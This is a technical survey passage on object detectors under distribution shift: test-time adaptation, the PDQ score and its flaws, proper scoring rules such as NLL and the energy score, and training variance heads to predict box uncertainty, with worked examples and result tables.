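The gain is 0.25 points on COCO-O and 0.09 on COCO-C, but the method takes almost twice as long to run. On COCO-C the 95% confidence interval is 0.06 to 0.11, so the improvement is probably real but far too small to matter in most uses. The COCO-O gain also depends on the method's design. Two other versions changed the score by +0.11 and −0.09, and Chen and colleagues compared the versions directly on the COCO-O test images.

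Test-time adaptation lets the detector keep learning without labels while it is in use. Earlier methods updated all of the detector's weights, which is slow and can erase what it learned from labelled images. Yoo, Lee and colleagues instead attach small modules to the backbone and update only those, leaving the original weights intact (*What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update in Continually Changing Test Domains?*, 2023). The modules add less than 1% to the backbone's parameters and have no effect on the output at the start.

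Without labels, the modules need another target. Before use, Yoo and colleagues record the mean $\mu_{\text{tr}}$ and variance $\Sigma_{\text{tr}}$ of the backbone's features on 2,000 training images. During use, they keep a running mean $\mu_{\text{te}}$ of the features on incoming images and adjust the modules to bring it closer to the recorded one. Treating both sets of features as normal distributions with the same variance, they minimise the divergence between them, which then reduces to

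$$L_{\text{img}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mu_{\text{te}}-\mu_{\text{tr}})^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\text{tr}}^{-1}\,(\mu_{\text{te}}-\mu_{\text{tr}}).$$

For example, if fog lowers the average strength of a feature, the modules learn to raise it back. A second term does the same for each object class separately and gives rare classes more weight. To save time, the detector skips updates while $L_{\text{img}}$ is small and stable, and resumes them when it jumps, as it does when the weather changes.

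Yoo and colleagues report gains over earlier approaches of up to 4.9 points on COCO-C and up to 7.9 on SHIFT, a driving dataset with changing conditions, at about 20 frames per second or more. Typical gains are smaller. The modules can also correct differences that are not errors. For example, a street at night may have fewer pedestrians than the training images, which changes the average features even if every image is clear. Matching each class separately reduces this problem, but it relies on the detector's own class predictions and leaves out every region the detector scores as more likely background than object, so objects it misses entirely don't contribute to that part of the correction.

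### The loss that remains

Faster R-CNN trained on repainted images still loses 41% on COCO-C and 53% on Cityscapes-C. A detector with averaged weights still loses 22% on the corrupted infrared images, and nearly 90% under low contrast. The DINOv3 detector loses only 16% on COCO-C, but Chen and colleagues measured its running time without GramLoop at 2.7 seconds per image on a data-centre processor. A car at 50 km/h travels 38 metres in that time. Detectors fast enough for a car have to be much smaller, and they lose more.

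A system that relies on such a detector will therefore act on some wrong detections, and an average loss doesn't show which ones they are. A probabilistic detector also gives an uncertainty for each detection, which can help identify the wrong ones, but only if it increases with the error. Objects without a candidate box have no such uncertainty, so this method can't reveal that the detector missed them.

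## Scoring a detector's stated uncertainty

Checking whether a detector's stated uncertainties match its errors requires a score other than mAP, because mAP uses only the order of the confidences and ignores any spread stated around a box. Hall and colleagues showed this for the confidences with simulated detections on COCO. When they gradually lowered the probability of the correct class, mAP did not change as long as that class remained the most probable.

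### The probabilistic box

In a probabilistic box, $\mathcal{N}_0$ is the Gaussian distribution for the top-left corner and $\mathcal{N}_1$ the one for the bottom-right corner, each with a covariance matrix that gives its spread. Together they determine the probability that a pixel $(u,v)$ lies inside the box:

$$P(u,v) = \int_0^{v}\!\!\int_0^{u} \mathcal{N}_0\,du'\,dv' \;\times\; \int_v^{H}\!\!\int_u^{W} \mathcal{N}_1\,du'\,dv' ,$$

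where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the image. The first factor is the probability that the top-left corner lies above and to the left of the pixel. The second is the probability that the other corner lies below and to the right.

Suppose only the left edge is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. A pixel at the edge's expected position then has a 0.5 probability of being inside the box. The probability is 0.84 for a pixel 10 pixels further in and 0.16 for one 10 pixels further out.

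### Probability-based detection quality

PDQ, the score that Hall and colleagues proposed for such boxes, first rates every possible pair of a detection and a true object. The label quality $Q_L$ is the probability that the detection gives to the object's true class, even if another class has a higher one. The spatial quality $Q_S$ compares the pixel probabilities with the object's outline. If $S$ is the set of pixels that belong to the object and $V$ the set of pixels that the detection covers outside the object's true box, then

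$$Q_S = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\ln P(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in V}\ln\bigl(1-P(x)\bigr)\right).$$

The first sum lowers the quality when object pixels have a low probability, and the second lowers it when background pixels have a high probability. Pixels inside the true box but not on the object, such as the sky between an aeroplane's wings, have no effect. If a dataset has boxes but no outlines, every pixel in the true box counts as part of the object.

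An ordinary box has no spread, so a single missed pixel would have probability 0 and reduce the quality to 0. To avoid this, Hall and colleagues assign a probability of $10^{-14}$ to pixels outside an ordinary box and $1-10^{-14}$ to pixels inside it. Each missed pixel then adds 32.2 to the sum of negative logarithms. A box that misses 5% of an object's pixels and covers no background has a spatial quality of $e^{-0.05 \times 32.2} = 0.2$.

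A modest spread greatly raises the spatial quality. Suppose the object is a rectangle 100 pixels wide, and the missed 5% is a strip along its left edge. If the detector keeps the same box but assigns that edge a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the spatial quality rises from 0.2 to about 0.9.

The quality of the pair is the geometric mean of the two parts, $\sqrt{Q_S \cdot Q_L}$. A label probability of 0.8 and a spatial quality of 0.2 give $\sqrt{0.16} = 0.4$. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of detections and objects with the highest total quality in each image. The final score adds up the qualities $q_i$ of all pairs in the dataset and divides by the number of pairs (true positives, TP), missed objects (false negatives, FN) and false detections (false positives, FP):

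$$\text{PDQ} = \frac{\sum_i q_i}{N_{\text{TP}} + N_{\text{FN}} + N_{\text{FP}}} .$$

If the data contain only the pair in the example, PDQ is 0.4. Adding either one false detection or one missed object would halve it to 0.2.

Hall and colleagues tested PDQ with a simulated detector that shifted the true box corners of COCO objects by random errors of known variance. For every size of error, PDQ was highest when the detector stated the variance that produced the errors.

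Feng and colleagues note that PDQ assumes box corners follow Gaussian distributions and works only for boxes in the image plane, so it cannot score a detector that outputs a different distribution or 3D boxes.

### The effect of the confidence threshold

PDQ has no threshold of its own, but it depends strongly on which detections the user passes to it. Hall and colleagues scored several detectors on COCO after discarding detections with confidence below 0.5 or 0.05. In the table, PDQ is multiplied by 100, like mAP, and a detection counts as correct if PDQ pairs it with an object.

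| Detector | Threshold | mAP | PDQ | Correct detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt | 0.5 | 37.4 | 11.9 | 24,523 | 20,444 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt | 0.05 | 39.0 | 4.4 | 29,922 | 130,009 |
| SSD with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5 | 15.8 | 12.8 | 10,510 | 2,165 |
| SSD with Monte Carlo dropout | 0.05 | 19.5 | 1.3 | 24,843 | 461,074 |
| Faster R-CNN with added spreads | 0.5 | 35.5 | 28.4 | 23,434 | 10,016 |

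Lowering the confidence threshold raises mAP, because the extra correct detections add recall and the extra false ones rank low. But PDQ falls by more than half, because every false detection adds one to the denominator whatever its confidence. A detector set up for a high mAP will therefore score poorly on PDQ until its user discards the low-confidence detections.

The last row shows the effect of adding stated spreads. Hall and colleagues took the boxes that non-maximum suppression normally deletes as duplicates and used their scatter as the spread of the surviving box. PDQ rose from 11.9 to 28.4, while mAP fell slightly. The SSD detector estimates its spreads with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with randomly disabled units. It has a higher PDQ than the plain Faster R-CNN but less than half its mAP.

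### The challenge and tuning to the score

*The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge* (Skinner, Hall and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that ranked entries by PDQ. Entrants had to detect 30 of COCO's classes in simulated video from a robot's camera, recorded by day and night in three environments and at three heights. The simulator supplied an exact outline for every object. The competition provided no training set, so entrants chose their own training images.

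A Faster R-CNN led the early leaderboard with a PDQ of 14.1, even though it gave every box the same covariance, so the covariance did not show which boxes were uncertain. A YOLOv3 detector had the highest average quality for the objects it found, but it missed 83% of all objects, compared with 67% for the leader, and scored 8.2.

Ammirato and Berg (2019) describe their second-place entry in *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection*. Adding synthetic training images and random brightness changes raised their detector's mAP on a validation scene from 12.1 to 14.1 but lowered its PDQ from 7.2 to 5.7, mainly because it made more false detections. They then adjusted the network's output without changing the network itself. In every row of the table, all detections have a stated confidence of 1.0.

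| Threshold | Stated variance of each corner coordinate | Box size | PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.5 | unchanged | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | unchanged | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | unchanged | 15.8 |
| 0.5 | 20% of box width or height | unchanged | 16.4 |
| 0.5 | 20% of box width or height | 10% smaller | 18.1 |
| 0.5 | 20% of box width or height | 20% smaller | 14.7 |

Giving every box the same constant variance more than doubled the score. Developers who report that a new method of estimating spreads has doubled PDQ should therefore compare it with a constant variance, because the gain may have nothing to do with knowing which boxes are uncertain. The detector also missed more objects with the best threshold (10,546 of 15,240) than with no threshold (7,978).

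Replacing all confidences with 1.0 also raised PDQ, although it removes the information that PDQ was meant to reward. Ammirato and Berg remark that this seems contrary to the spirit of PDQ. To see why the score rises, suppose a detection has a 60% chance of lying on an object, and that its box and class are right if it does. If the detector states a probability of 0.6, the expected quality is $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.6} = 0.46$. If it states 1.0, the expected quality is 0.6, and a false detection lowers the score equally in both cases.

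*An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2021) systematically searched for the best settings for a combination of two detectors. It also found that shrinking boxes by 10% worked best. Shrinking them by 10% rather than 5% raised the combination's PDQ by 0.5, while adding Monte Carlo dropout raised it by only 0.03.

However, they found the opposite effect of threshold from the earlier results, with a higher PDQ at 0.018 (22.6) than at 0.5 (20.9). Their figures are consistent only if a low-confidence false detection counts as less than one. With their counts, the original formula gives about 12.0 at the low threshold and 20.3 at the high one, which reverses the order. PDQ values from different papers are therefore comparable only if both the formula and the threshold are the same.

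### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians have a name for scores that a forecaster cannot improve by misreporting. Let $S(p,y)$ be the score of a stated distribution $p$ when the outcome is $y$, with lower values better, and let $p^*$ be the distribution from which outcomes really come. The score is a proper scoring rule if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\,S(p^*,y) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\,S(p,y) \quad\text{for every } p .$$

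*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses this standard definition and calls a rule strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = p^*$. The condition concerns averages over many outcomes, so an incorrect $p$ can still score better than $p^*$ on a single outcome by chance.

Two proper rules are common for classes. If $p_k$ is the stated probability of class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the Brier score and the negative log likelihood (NLL) are

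$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\ln p_{\text{true}} .$$

NLL is a local rule, meaning it depends only on the probability stated for the actual outcome. The Brier score also depends on how the detector distributes the remaining probability. For example, two detectors might both give the true class a probability of 0.3, but the first puts the remaining 0.7 on one wrong class, while the second puts 0.1 on each of seven wrong classes. Both have an NLL of 1.20, but the Brier score is 0.98 for the first and 0.56 for the second.

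For a box with true coordinates $z$, a stated Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ has, apart from a constant,

$$\text{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\Sigma .$$

The first term measures the error relative to the stated spread, and the second grows with the spread, so a detector cannot get a good score just by stating a huge spread.

Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, proposed adding the energy score. With $Z$ and $Z'$ as two boxes drawn independently from the stated distribution, it is

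$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Z - z\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Z - Z'\rVert .$$

The first term is the average distance of the drawn boxes from the true one. The second subtracts part of the distance that comes from the spread of the drawn boxes. Harakeh and Waslander estimate both terms from 1,000 draws per box. The energy score is non-local because probability placed near the true box counts for more than probability placed far away.

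### Spreads that are too small or too large

A wrong spread affects the two box scores differently. For a single coordinate with an error of 10 pixels, the NLL is $10^2/(2\sigma^2) + \ln\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the stated standard deviation.

| Stated spread in pixels | NLL | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary box) | infinite | 10.0 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 12.5 |

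A spread five times too small raises NLL by 10.4, while one five times too large raises it by only 1.1. The energy score rises by 2.9 for the smaller spread and 6.5 for the larger one. NLL grows without limit as the spread shrinks towards zero, but rises only with the logarithm of the spread as the spread grows. The energy score approaches the error itself as the spread shrinks, and rises roughly in proportion to large spreads. Both rules are still proper. If a coordinate's errors really have a standard deviation of 10 pixels, both average scores are lowest when the detector states 10.

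Harakeh and Waslander found the same pattern with real boxes. They gave every box from a trained DETR the same variance, varied it from 0.01 to 100,000, and calculated the scores separately for accurate boxes (IoU above 0.5) and inaccurate ones. The variance with the lowest NLL was 100 times smaller for the accurate boxes. Away from the minimum, NLL rose more steeply towards small variances, while the energy score rose more steeply towards large ones. This difference also matters in training, because NLL only lightly penalizes a network for predicting large variances everywhere.

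For the same reason, each score can miss a fault that the other reveals. DETR trained with NLL predicted large spreads whatever the error, which kept its NLL nearly constant on correctly placed boxes, but the energy score revealed the problem. Detectors trained with a third, non-proper loss predicted very small spreads. Their energy scores were close to those of detectors trained with the energy score, but their NLL was much higher. Harakeh and Waslander therefore recommend reporting a local and a non-local scoring rule together.

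### Why PDQ is not proper

Harakeh and Waslander argue that PDQ is not a proper scoring rule. They support this with three predictions for one true box, each with a variance of 50 for every coordinate.

| Predicted box | NLL (lower is better) | Energy score (lower is better) | Spatial quality in PDQ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pixels too small on every side | 20.49 | 23.10 | 51.9% |
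| 15 pixels too large on every side | 20.49 | 23.10 | 46.0% |
| 14 pixels too large on every side | 19.33 | 21.21 | 50.0% |

The third box has the smallest error and the best NLL and energy score, but the first box gets a higher PDQ score. One reason is that a box that is too large covers more background pixels than an equally wrong small box leaves out object pixels. Small boxes therefore tend to score better, which is consistent with the gain that challenge entrants got from shrinking theirs.

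The example shows a bias, but it does not prove that PDQ is improper, because it considers only a single outcome. Two proper rules can also rank the same predictions differently, as NLL and the energy score do.

PDQ's label part allows a firmer argument. Suppose a detector always places its box perfectly, and a certain kind of blurred figure is a pedestrian in 70% of cases and a cyclist in 30%. The table compares the detector's average score when it states different probabilities.

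| Stated for pedestrian / cyclist | Mean Brier score (lower is better) | Mean NLL (lower is better) | Mean pair quality in PDQ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.750 |
| 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.762 |
| 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.60 | infinite | 0.700 |

The two proper rules give the best score to a detector that states the true probabilities, while PDQ gives a higher score to one that exaggerates them. The gain from exaggerating is small here, but it is much larger when the doubt is about whether there is an object at all, as in the earlier example with a 60% chance. Hall and colleagues' experiment, which varied the true and the stated variance, doesn't contradict this because it tested only the spread.

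### Sorting detections before scoring

NLL and the energy score need a true box to compare with the stated one, and a detector's output does not come with that pairing. Harakeh and Waslander therefore sort the detections first. They discard those below the confidence threshold that gives the best balance of precision and recall on ordinary COCO images, then classify the rest by their highest IoU with any true object:

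| Category | Condition | Class score | Box score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | IoU of at least 0.5 | against the object's class | against the object's box |
| Duplicate | as above, but a more confident detection has the same object | against the object's class | against the object's box |
| Localisation error | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | against the object's class | against the object's box |
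| False positive | IoU of 0.1 or less | against "background" | none |

For true positives and duplicates, Harakeh and Waslander repeat the scoring with stricter IoU thresholds up to 0.95 and average the results, as COCO does for AP. A well-placed box with the wrong class counts as a true positive, and the class score reflects the error. For false positives, which have no true box, they report only the spread of the stated distribution.

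This distinguishes errors that AP treats the same. In the street scene from the first section, AP counted the box on pedestrian B (IoU 0.44) and the box on the lamp post as false positives. Here the box on pedestrian B is a localisation error, and its box score is better if the detector predicted a large spread for it than if it predicted a small one.

Scoring each category separately can also show which detector does better on each. For example, on localisation errors, for which large spreads are appropriate, DETR trained with NLL had slightly better energy scores than DETR trained with the energy score. The version trained with the energy score did better on true positives, which are at least twice as numerous as localisation errors.

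Hess, Petersson and Svensson (2022), in *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction*, argue that sorting detections by IoU alone ignores the stated uncertainty. A box with a low IoU but a large spread may describe an object better than one with a higher IoU but a small spread. The confidence threshold causes a similar problem. In one of their images, DETR puts two boxes on a person, a badly placed one with a confidence of 0.96 and a well-placed one with 0.4. Discarding the second box gives a large box error, although the detector had also found the right position.

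The field has not settled on one method. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) scores a range for each coordinate with the interval score, another proper rule. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should miss the true value $z$ in a fraction $\alpha$ of cases, this is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-z,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(z-u,\,0) .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a range 20 pixels wide scores 20 if it contains the true edge and 80 if the edge lies 3 pixels outside it.

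*Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) instead uses one threshold for error and one for uncertainty to classify each prediction as accurate or inaccurate and as certain or uncertain. It reports how many certain predictions are accurate, how many inaccurate ones are uncertain, and what share of all predictions are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. The paper cautions that even good uncertainty estimates need not score highly on the last measure, because an uncertain prediction can still be accurate. The uncertainty threshold is the mean uncertainty on the validation data. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten would also multiply the threshold by ten and leave all three results unchanged, so these measures test the order of the uncertainties but not their size.

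### Missed objects

When a detector misses an object, it outputs no box for it, so the object is not included in the averages for true positives or localisation errors. Harakeh and Waslander deliberately leave missed objects out because, they argue, a probabilistic analysis adds nothing to existing ways of studying them. But the detector misses many objects. Their Faster R-CNN has about 23,000 true positives on COCO's validation images, which contain 36,781 objects by Hall and colleagues' count.

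As with precision in the first section, the omission can make a score improve under shift. Suppose a detector finds ten pedestrians in clear weather. Eight have an energy score of 4 and two distant ones have a score of 14, so the mean is 6. In fog, the detector misses the two distant pedestrians and the other eight scores worsen to 5, so the mean drops to 5, an apparent improvement.

In Harakeh and Waslander's tests, detectors' uncertainty estimates for classes and boxes scored noticeably worse on corrupted COCO images and on naturally shifted photographs from another collection, Open Images. The scores leave out missed objects, so the true loss may be larger than they suggest. With corrupted copies, a tester can remove this effect by comparing scores only for objects found in both the clean and the corrupted version, and by reporting separately how many objects the corruption made the detector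 miss.

Hess and colleagues include missed objects in the score itself. They treat the detector's whole output for an image as one distribution over sets of objects and score it by the NLL of the true set. Each detection $i$ represents an object that exists with probability $r_i$ and, if it exists, has a stated class distribution and box distribution. Because the correct matching between detections and objects is unknown, the likelihood sums over all possible pairings, though in practice the 25 most likely suffice.

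The likelihood would be zero if there were more objects than detections. To prevent this, Hess and colleagues remove detections with $r_i < 0.1$ from the list and merge them into a background density $\lambda(y) = \sum_i r_i\,p_i(y)$, where $p_i(y)$ is the density that detection $i$ states for an object $y$. This density describes where undetected objects are likely to be. For the best pairing alone, the score splits into

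$$\underbrace{-\sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln\bigl(r_i\,p_i(c_j)\bigr)}_{\text{classes}} \;\underbrace{-\sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln p_i(b_j)}_{\text{boxes}} \;\underbrace{-\sum_{\text{false}} \ln(1-r_i)}_{\text{false detections}} \;\underbrace{+\int\!\lambda(y)\,dy-\sum_{\text{missed}} \ln\lambda(y_j)}_{\text{missed objects}} ,$$

where $c_j$ and $b_j$ are the true class and box of object $j$. *An Uncertainty-Aware Performance Measure for Multi-Object Tracking* (2021) had introduced a similar division for systems that follow objects over time. A false detection with a confidence of 0.95 adds 3.0 to the score and one with 0.1 adds only 0.1, while the original PDQ treats them alike. The method also accepts distributions other than Gaussians. Hess and colleagues obtained considerably lower NLL with a Laplace distribution, which allows for more frequent large errors.

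Even with a proper score, the total can hide what matters to a user. The table splits it for two versions of Faster R-CNN, one trained with the energy score and the other with a form of the set score itself:

| Part of the score, per image | Trained with energy score | Trained with set score |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 105.5 | 62.0 |
| Classes | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| False detections | 12.9 | 3.3 |
| Missed objects | 14.4 | 48.1 |
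| Total (lower is better) | 141.1 | 118.3 |

The second version has the best total of the nine detectors that Hess and colleagues tested, but its mAP is 32.6, against 37.3 for the first. Dividing the missed-object scores by their averages per object shows that the second version leaves about 2.3 objects per image to the background density, while the first leaves 0.4. The second version still has the better total because its boxes for detected objects are much better and its weak detections describe the missed objects fairly well. Hess and colleagues suggest a different detector, RetinaNet, when finding as many objects as possible matters most.

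The missed-object term also depends on weak detections near the object. If snow removes every candidate box around a pedestrian, $\lambda$ is close to zero there and the penalty becomes very large. Hess and colleagues had to exclude some cases with infinite NLL for two of the Faster R-CNN versions, including the one trained with the energy score. Such cases could become more common under shift, so a tester who excludes them should report how many were excluded for the clean and shifted images.

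## Training a detector to predict the spread of each box

Detectors that predict a spread most often do so with a variance head, a branch of the network that estimates how far each box coordinate is likely to be off. It is trained with the rest of the detector on the same labelled boxes, and prediction needs only one run of the network per image.

### How a variance head learns

A variance head adds four outputs for every candidate box, one for the spread of each coordinate. No dataset has labels for these spreads, so the network learns them from its own errors. It treats each coordinate as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the labelled coordinate $z$, which is $(z-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$ up to a constant.

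A larger $\sigma$ lowers the first term and raises the second. Their sum is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error over all boxes with similar features. Suppose the detector typically places the edge of a clearly visible car 2 pixels off and the edge of a half-hidden car 20 pixels off. The variance head then learns to output a $\sigma$ of about 2 pixels for clear edges and 20 for hidden ones. It can only output the typical error of similar boxes in training, not the error of an individual box.

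The spread also changes how much each box influences training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted position is $(\mu - z)/\sigma^2$. With $\sigma$ fixed at 1, which gives the ordinary squared error, the gradients for the two cars are 2 and 20, so the hidden car dominates the update. With the learned spreads, they are $2/4 = 0.5$ and $20/400 = 0.05$, so the clear car's gradient is ten times as large as the hidden car's. This keeps ambiguous or badly drawn labels from distorting the rest of the training. The drawback is that once the network predicts a large spread for a difficult box, the gradient is too small to improve the box's position much.

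He, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Bounding Box Regression with Uncertainty for Accurate Object Detection*, found that gradients could explode early in training because $\sigma$ is in the denominator. Their network therefore predicts $\alpha = \ln\sigma^2$, and the loss becomes

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\alpha}(z-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha .$$

For an error of 2 and a predicted spread of 0.1, the gradient with respect to $\sigma$ is about −4,000, while the gradient with respect to $\alpha$ is about −200. Predicting the logarithm also keeps the variance positive whatever number the network outputs. For errors above 1, He and colleagues replace the squared error with a term that grows only linearly. They start training with $\alpha$ close to 0, where the loss is almost the same as an ordinary detector's.

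### Two early uses of the spread

He and colleagues used the spread to improve box positions. NMS keeps the most confident box even if a neighbour has a more accurate edge. Their "variance voting" instead moves each coordinate of the kept box $b$ to a weighted average over all boxes $b_i$ that overlap it:

$$x = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i p_i/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad p_i = e^{-(1-\text{IoU}(b_i,b))^2/0.02} .$$

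Suppose the kept box spans pixels 100 to 150 horizontally, with a spread of 10 for its left edge, and a neighbour of the same height spans 110 to 150, with a spread of 2 for its left edge. Their IoU is 0.8, so the neighbour's $p_i$ is only 0.14. The neighbour's left edge still gets more weight than the kept box's because its spread is much smaller, so the kept box's left edge moves from 100 to about 108.

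The table shows AP on COCO as He and colleagues add each step. The last step, soft-NMS, lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them.

| Detector and backbone | Original | New loss | With voting | With soft-NMS too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 23.6 | 26.4 | 27.8 | 29.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 40.4 |

Soft-NMS alone adds 1.2 points to the first detector and 0.7 to the second, so not all of the gain comes from the spreads. The improvement is in boxes that fit their objects tightly. For Mask R-CNN, AP at an IoU threshold of 0.9 rises from 11.3 to 17.5, while AP50 falls from 59.8 to 58.7.

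*Gaussian YOLOv3* (Choi, Chun and colleagues, 2019) uses the spread to lower the confidence of poorly placed boxes. It multiplies the usual confidence by $1-\bar{u}$, where $\bar{u}$ is the mean of the four predicted variances. A detection with a confidence of 0.8 drops to 0.72 if $\bar{u}$ is 0.1 and to 0.40 if it is 0.5, which is below YOLOv3's default threshold of 0.5. This requires each variance to lie between 0 and 1, so the method passes it through a sigmoid function instead of using a logarithm. The predicted standard deviation of a box centre therefore can't exceed one grid cell, however poor the image.

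On KITTI, mAP rose from 80.5 to 83.6, and false positives at the default threshold fell from 1,681 to 985. On BDD100K, mAP rose from 14.9 to 18.4 and false positives fell by 41%. Correct detections increased on both datasets, so the changed confidence did more than act as a stricter threshold. The results don't separate the effect of the changed confidence from that of the new training loss. The detector still missed about two thirds of the objects on BDD100K at the default threshold.

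Both papers tested on ordinary images and judged the method mainly by AP, which can improve even if the spreads are the wrong size. Choi and colleagues show that the average predicted uncertainty for cars falls as IoU rises, so the spreads are at least in roughly the right order.

Feng and colleagues tested the spreads directly, using RetinaNet trained on BDD100K. They compared spreads predicted by a variance head with spreads calculated from the scatter of duplicate boxes, the method that had more than doubled PDQ for Hall and colleagues.

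| Source of the spread | mAP | PDQ | NLL of boxes | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary RetinaNet) | 28.6 | – | – | 22.0 |
| Scatter of duplicates | 26.9 | 18.4 | 2,422 | 15.2 |
| Variance head | 28.5 | 33.3 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Variance head, overlapping boxes merged | 28.7 | 36.6 | 13.1 | 9.8 |

The scatter is a poor estimate because the duplicates come from the same network and the same part of the image. If they all stop short of a pedestrian's feet, the scatter is small even though every box is wrong. Merging boxes by their predicted spreads, much as in variance voting, improved both uncertainty scores but hardly changed mAP. Feng and colleagues also had the network predict a variance for its class scores, but this did not improve those scores.

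### Three training losses compared

Harakeh and Waslander asked whether NLL is a good loss for training a variance head. They added variance heads to DETR, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN and trained each detector on COCO with three different losses: NLL, the energy score and direct moment matching (DMM). For a single coordinate, DMM adds the error to the gap between the stated variance and the squared error:

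$$L_{\text{DMM}} = |z-\mu| + \bigl|\sigma^2 - (z-\mu)^2\bigr| .$$

The average absolute gap between the predicted variance and the squared error is not a proper scoring rule. It is smallest when the predicted variance equals the median squared error, which for Gaussian errors is 45% of the mean. The predicted standard deviation therefore comes out about a third too small.

The variance heads started with a standard deviation of 1 for every coordinate, which Harakeh and Waslander found essential for stable training. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN began with the ordinary box loss and shifted gradually to the new one, which had a weight of only 9% halfway through the transition. Without this gradual shift, training with NLL did not converge. DETR started from a fully trained detector with an AP of 42 and trained for another 50 passes through the data.

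They tested the nine detectors on several sets of images:

- COCO's validation images, unaltered;
- the same images at corruption severities 1, 3 and 5, with 18 types of corruption assigned to the images in turn;
- 9,351 photographs from Open Images that show COCO's classes;
- 1,852 Open Images photographs that contain none of COCO's classes, which people had checked by hand.

The table compares results on COCO and on the shifted Open Images photographs. The calibration error measures how much the observed frequency of errors differs from the frequency the predicted spreads imply. It is multiplied by 100 here, and lower is better.

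| Detector | Training loss | AP, COCO | AP, Open Images | Calibration error, COCO | Calibration error, Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | NLL | 37.1 | 35.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| DETR | DMM | 39.8 | 38.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| DETR | energy score | 40.0 | 39.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| RetinaNet | NLL | 35.1 | 34.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| RetinaNet | DMM | 36.3 | 34.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| RetinaNet | energy score | 36.0 | 35.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
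| Faster R-CNN | NLL | 37.1 | 34.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | DMM | 37.2 | 34.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | energy score | 37.3 | 34.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The energy score is the safest choice of the three losses. It gives much better calibrated spreads than NLL for DETR and RetinaNet and does about equally well for Faster R-CNN. NLL also lowers DETR's AP by almost 3 points. Even the best DETR with a variance head scores 2 points below the original detector.

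With the energy score, calibration error more than doubles from COCO to Open Images for all three detectors, although AP falls by only 0.7 to 2.6 points. The predicted spreads can therefore be wrong even when accuracy falls only slightly. Some of the increase in calibration error may come from the labels, because annotators drew the Open Images boxes by a different procedure.

For DETR and RetinaNet trained with NLL, the calibration error falls on the shifted images. Both detectors predict large spreads everywhere, and larger errors probably fit those spreads better. DETR's calibration error is still twice as high with NLL as with the energy score, so the drop from COCO to Open Images does not by itself show that NLL makes the spreads robust.

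On the corrupted images, where the box scores got worse, each detector's boxes had nearly the same squared error whichever loss was used to train it. The differences between the losses therefore came from the predicted spreads.

### Too few bad boxes to learn from

Harakeh and Waslander also plotted each box's entropy against its IoU with the true object. The entropy of a Gaussian increases with the logarithm of its spread and summarises the uncertainty of all four coordinates in a single number. A useful variance head should give lower entropy to better boxes. DETR's entropy falls steadily as IoU rises. With RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, entropy falls only between IoUs of about 0.5 and 0.9. Below 0.5, worse boxes have smaller predicted spreads.

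The likely cause is how each detector chooses which candidate boxes to compare with a true object during training. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN choose candidates that already overlap the object well, mostly with an IoU between 0.5 and 0.9. This works for learning to place a box, but it gives the variance head almost no badly placed boxes to train on, so the head never learns to give them a large spread. DETR pairs every object with a prediction, however bad, so its variance head is trained on errors of all sizes, even late in training.

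The same bad boxes explain why NLL works so poorly for DETR. They push up the predicted spreads, and because NLL penalises overly large spreads only lightly, the spreads stay large for good boxes too. With NLL, detectors that used more low-IoU boxes in training had higher entropy and lost more AP. With the energy score, entropy was about the same for all three detectors. Training on a wide range of boxes therefore seems to need a loss that penalises excessive spreads more heavily than NLL does. However, the three detectors differ in many other ways, and Harakeh and Waslander did not test this explanation by retraining one of them with a different selection of boxes.

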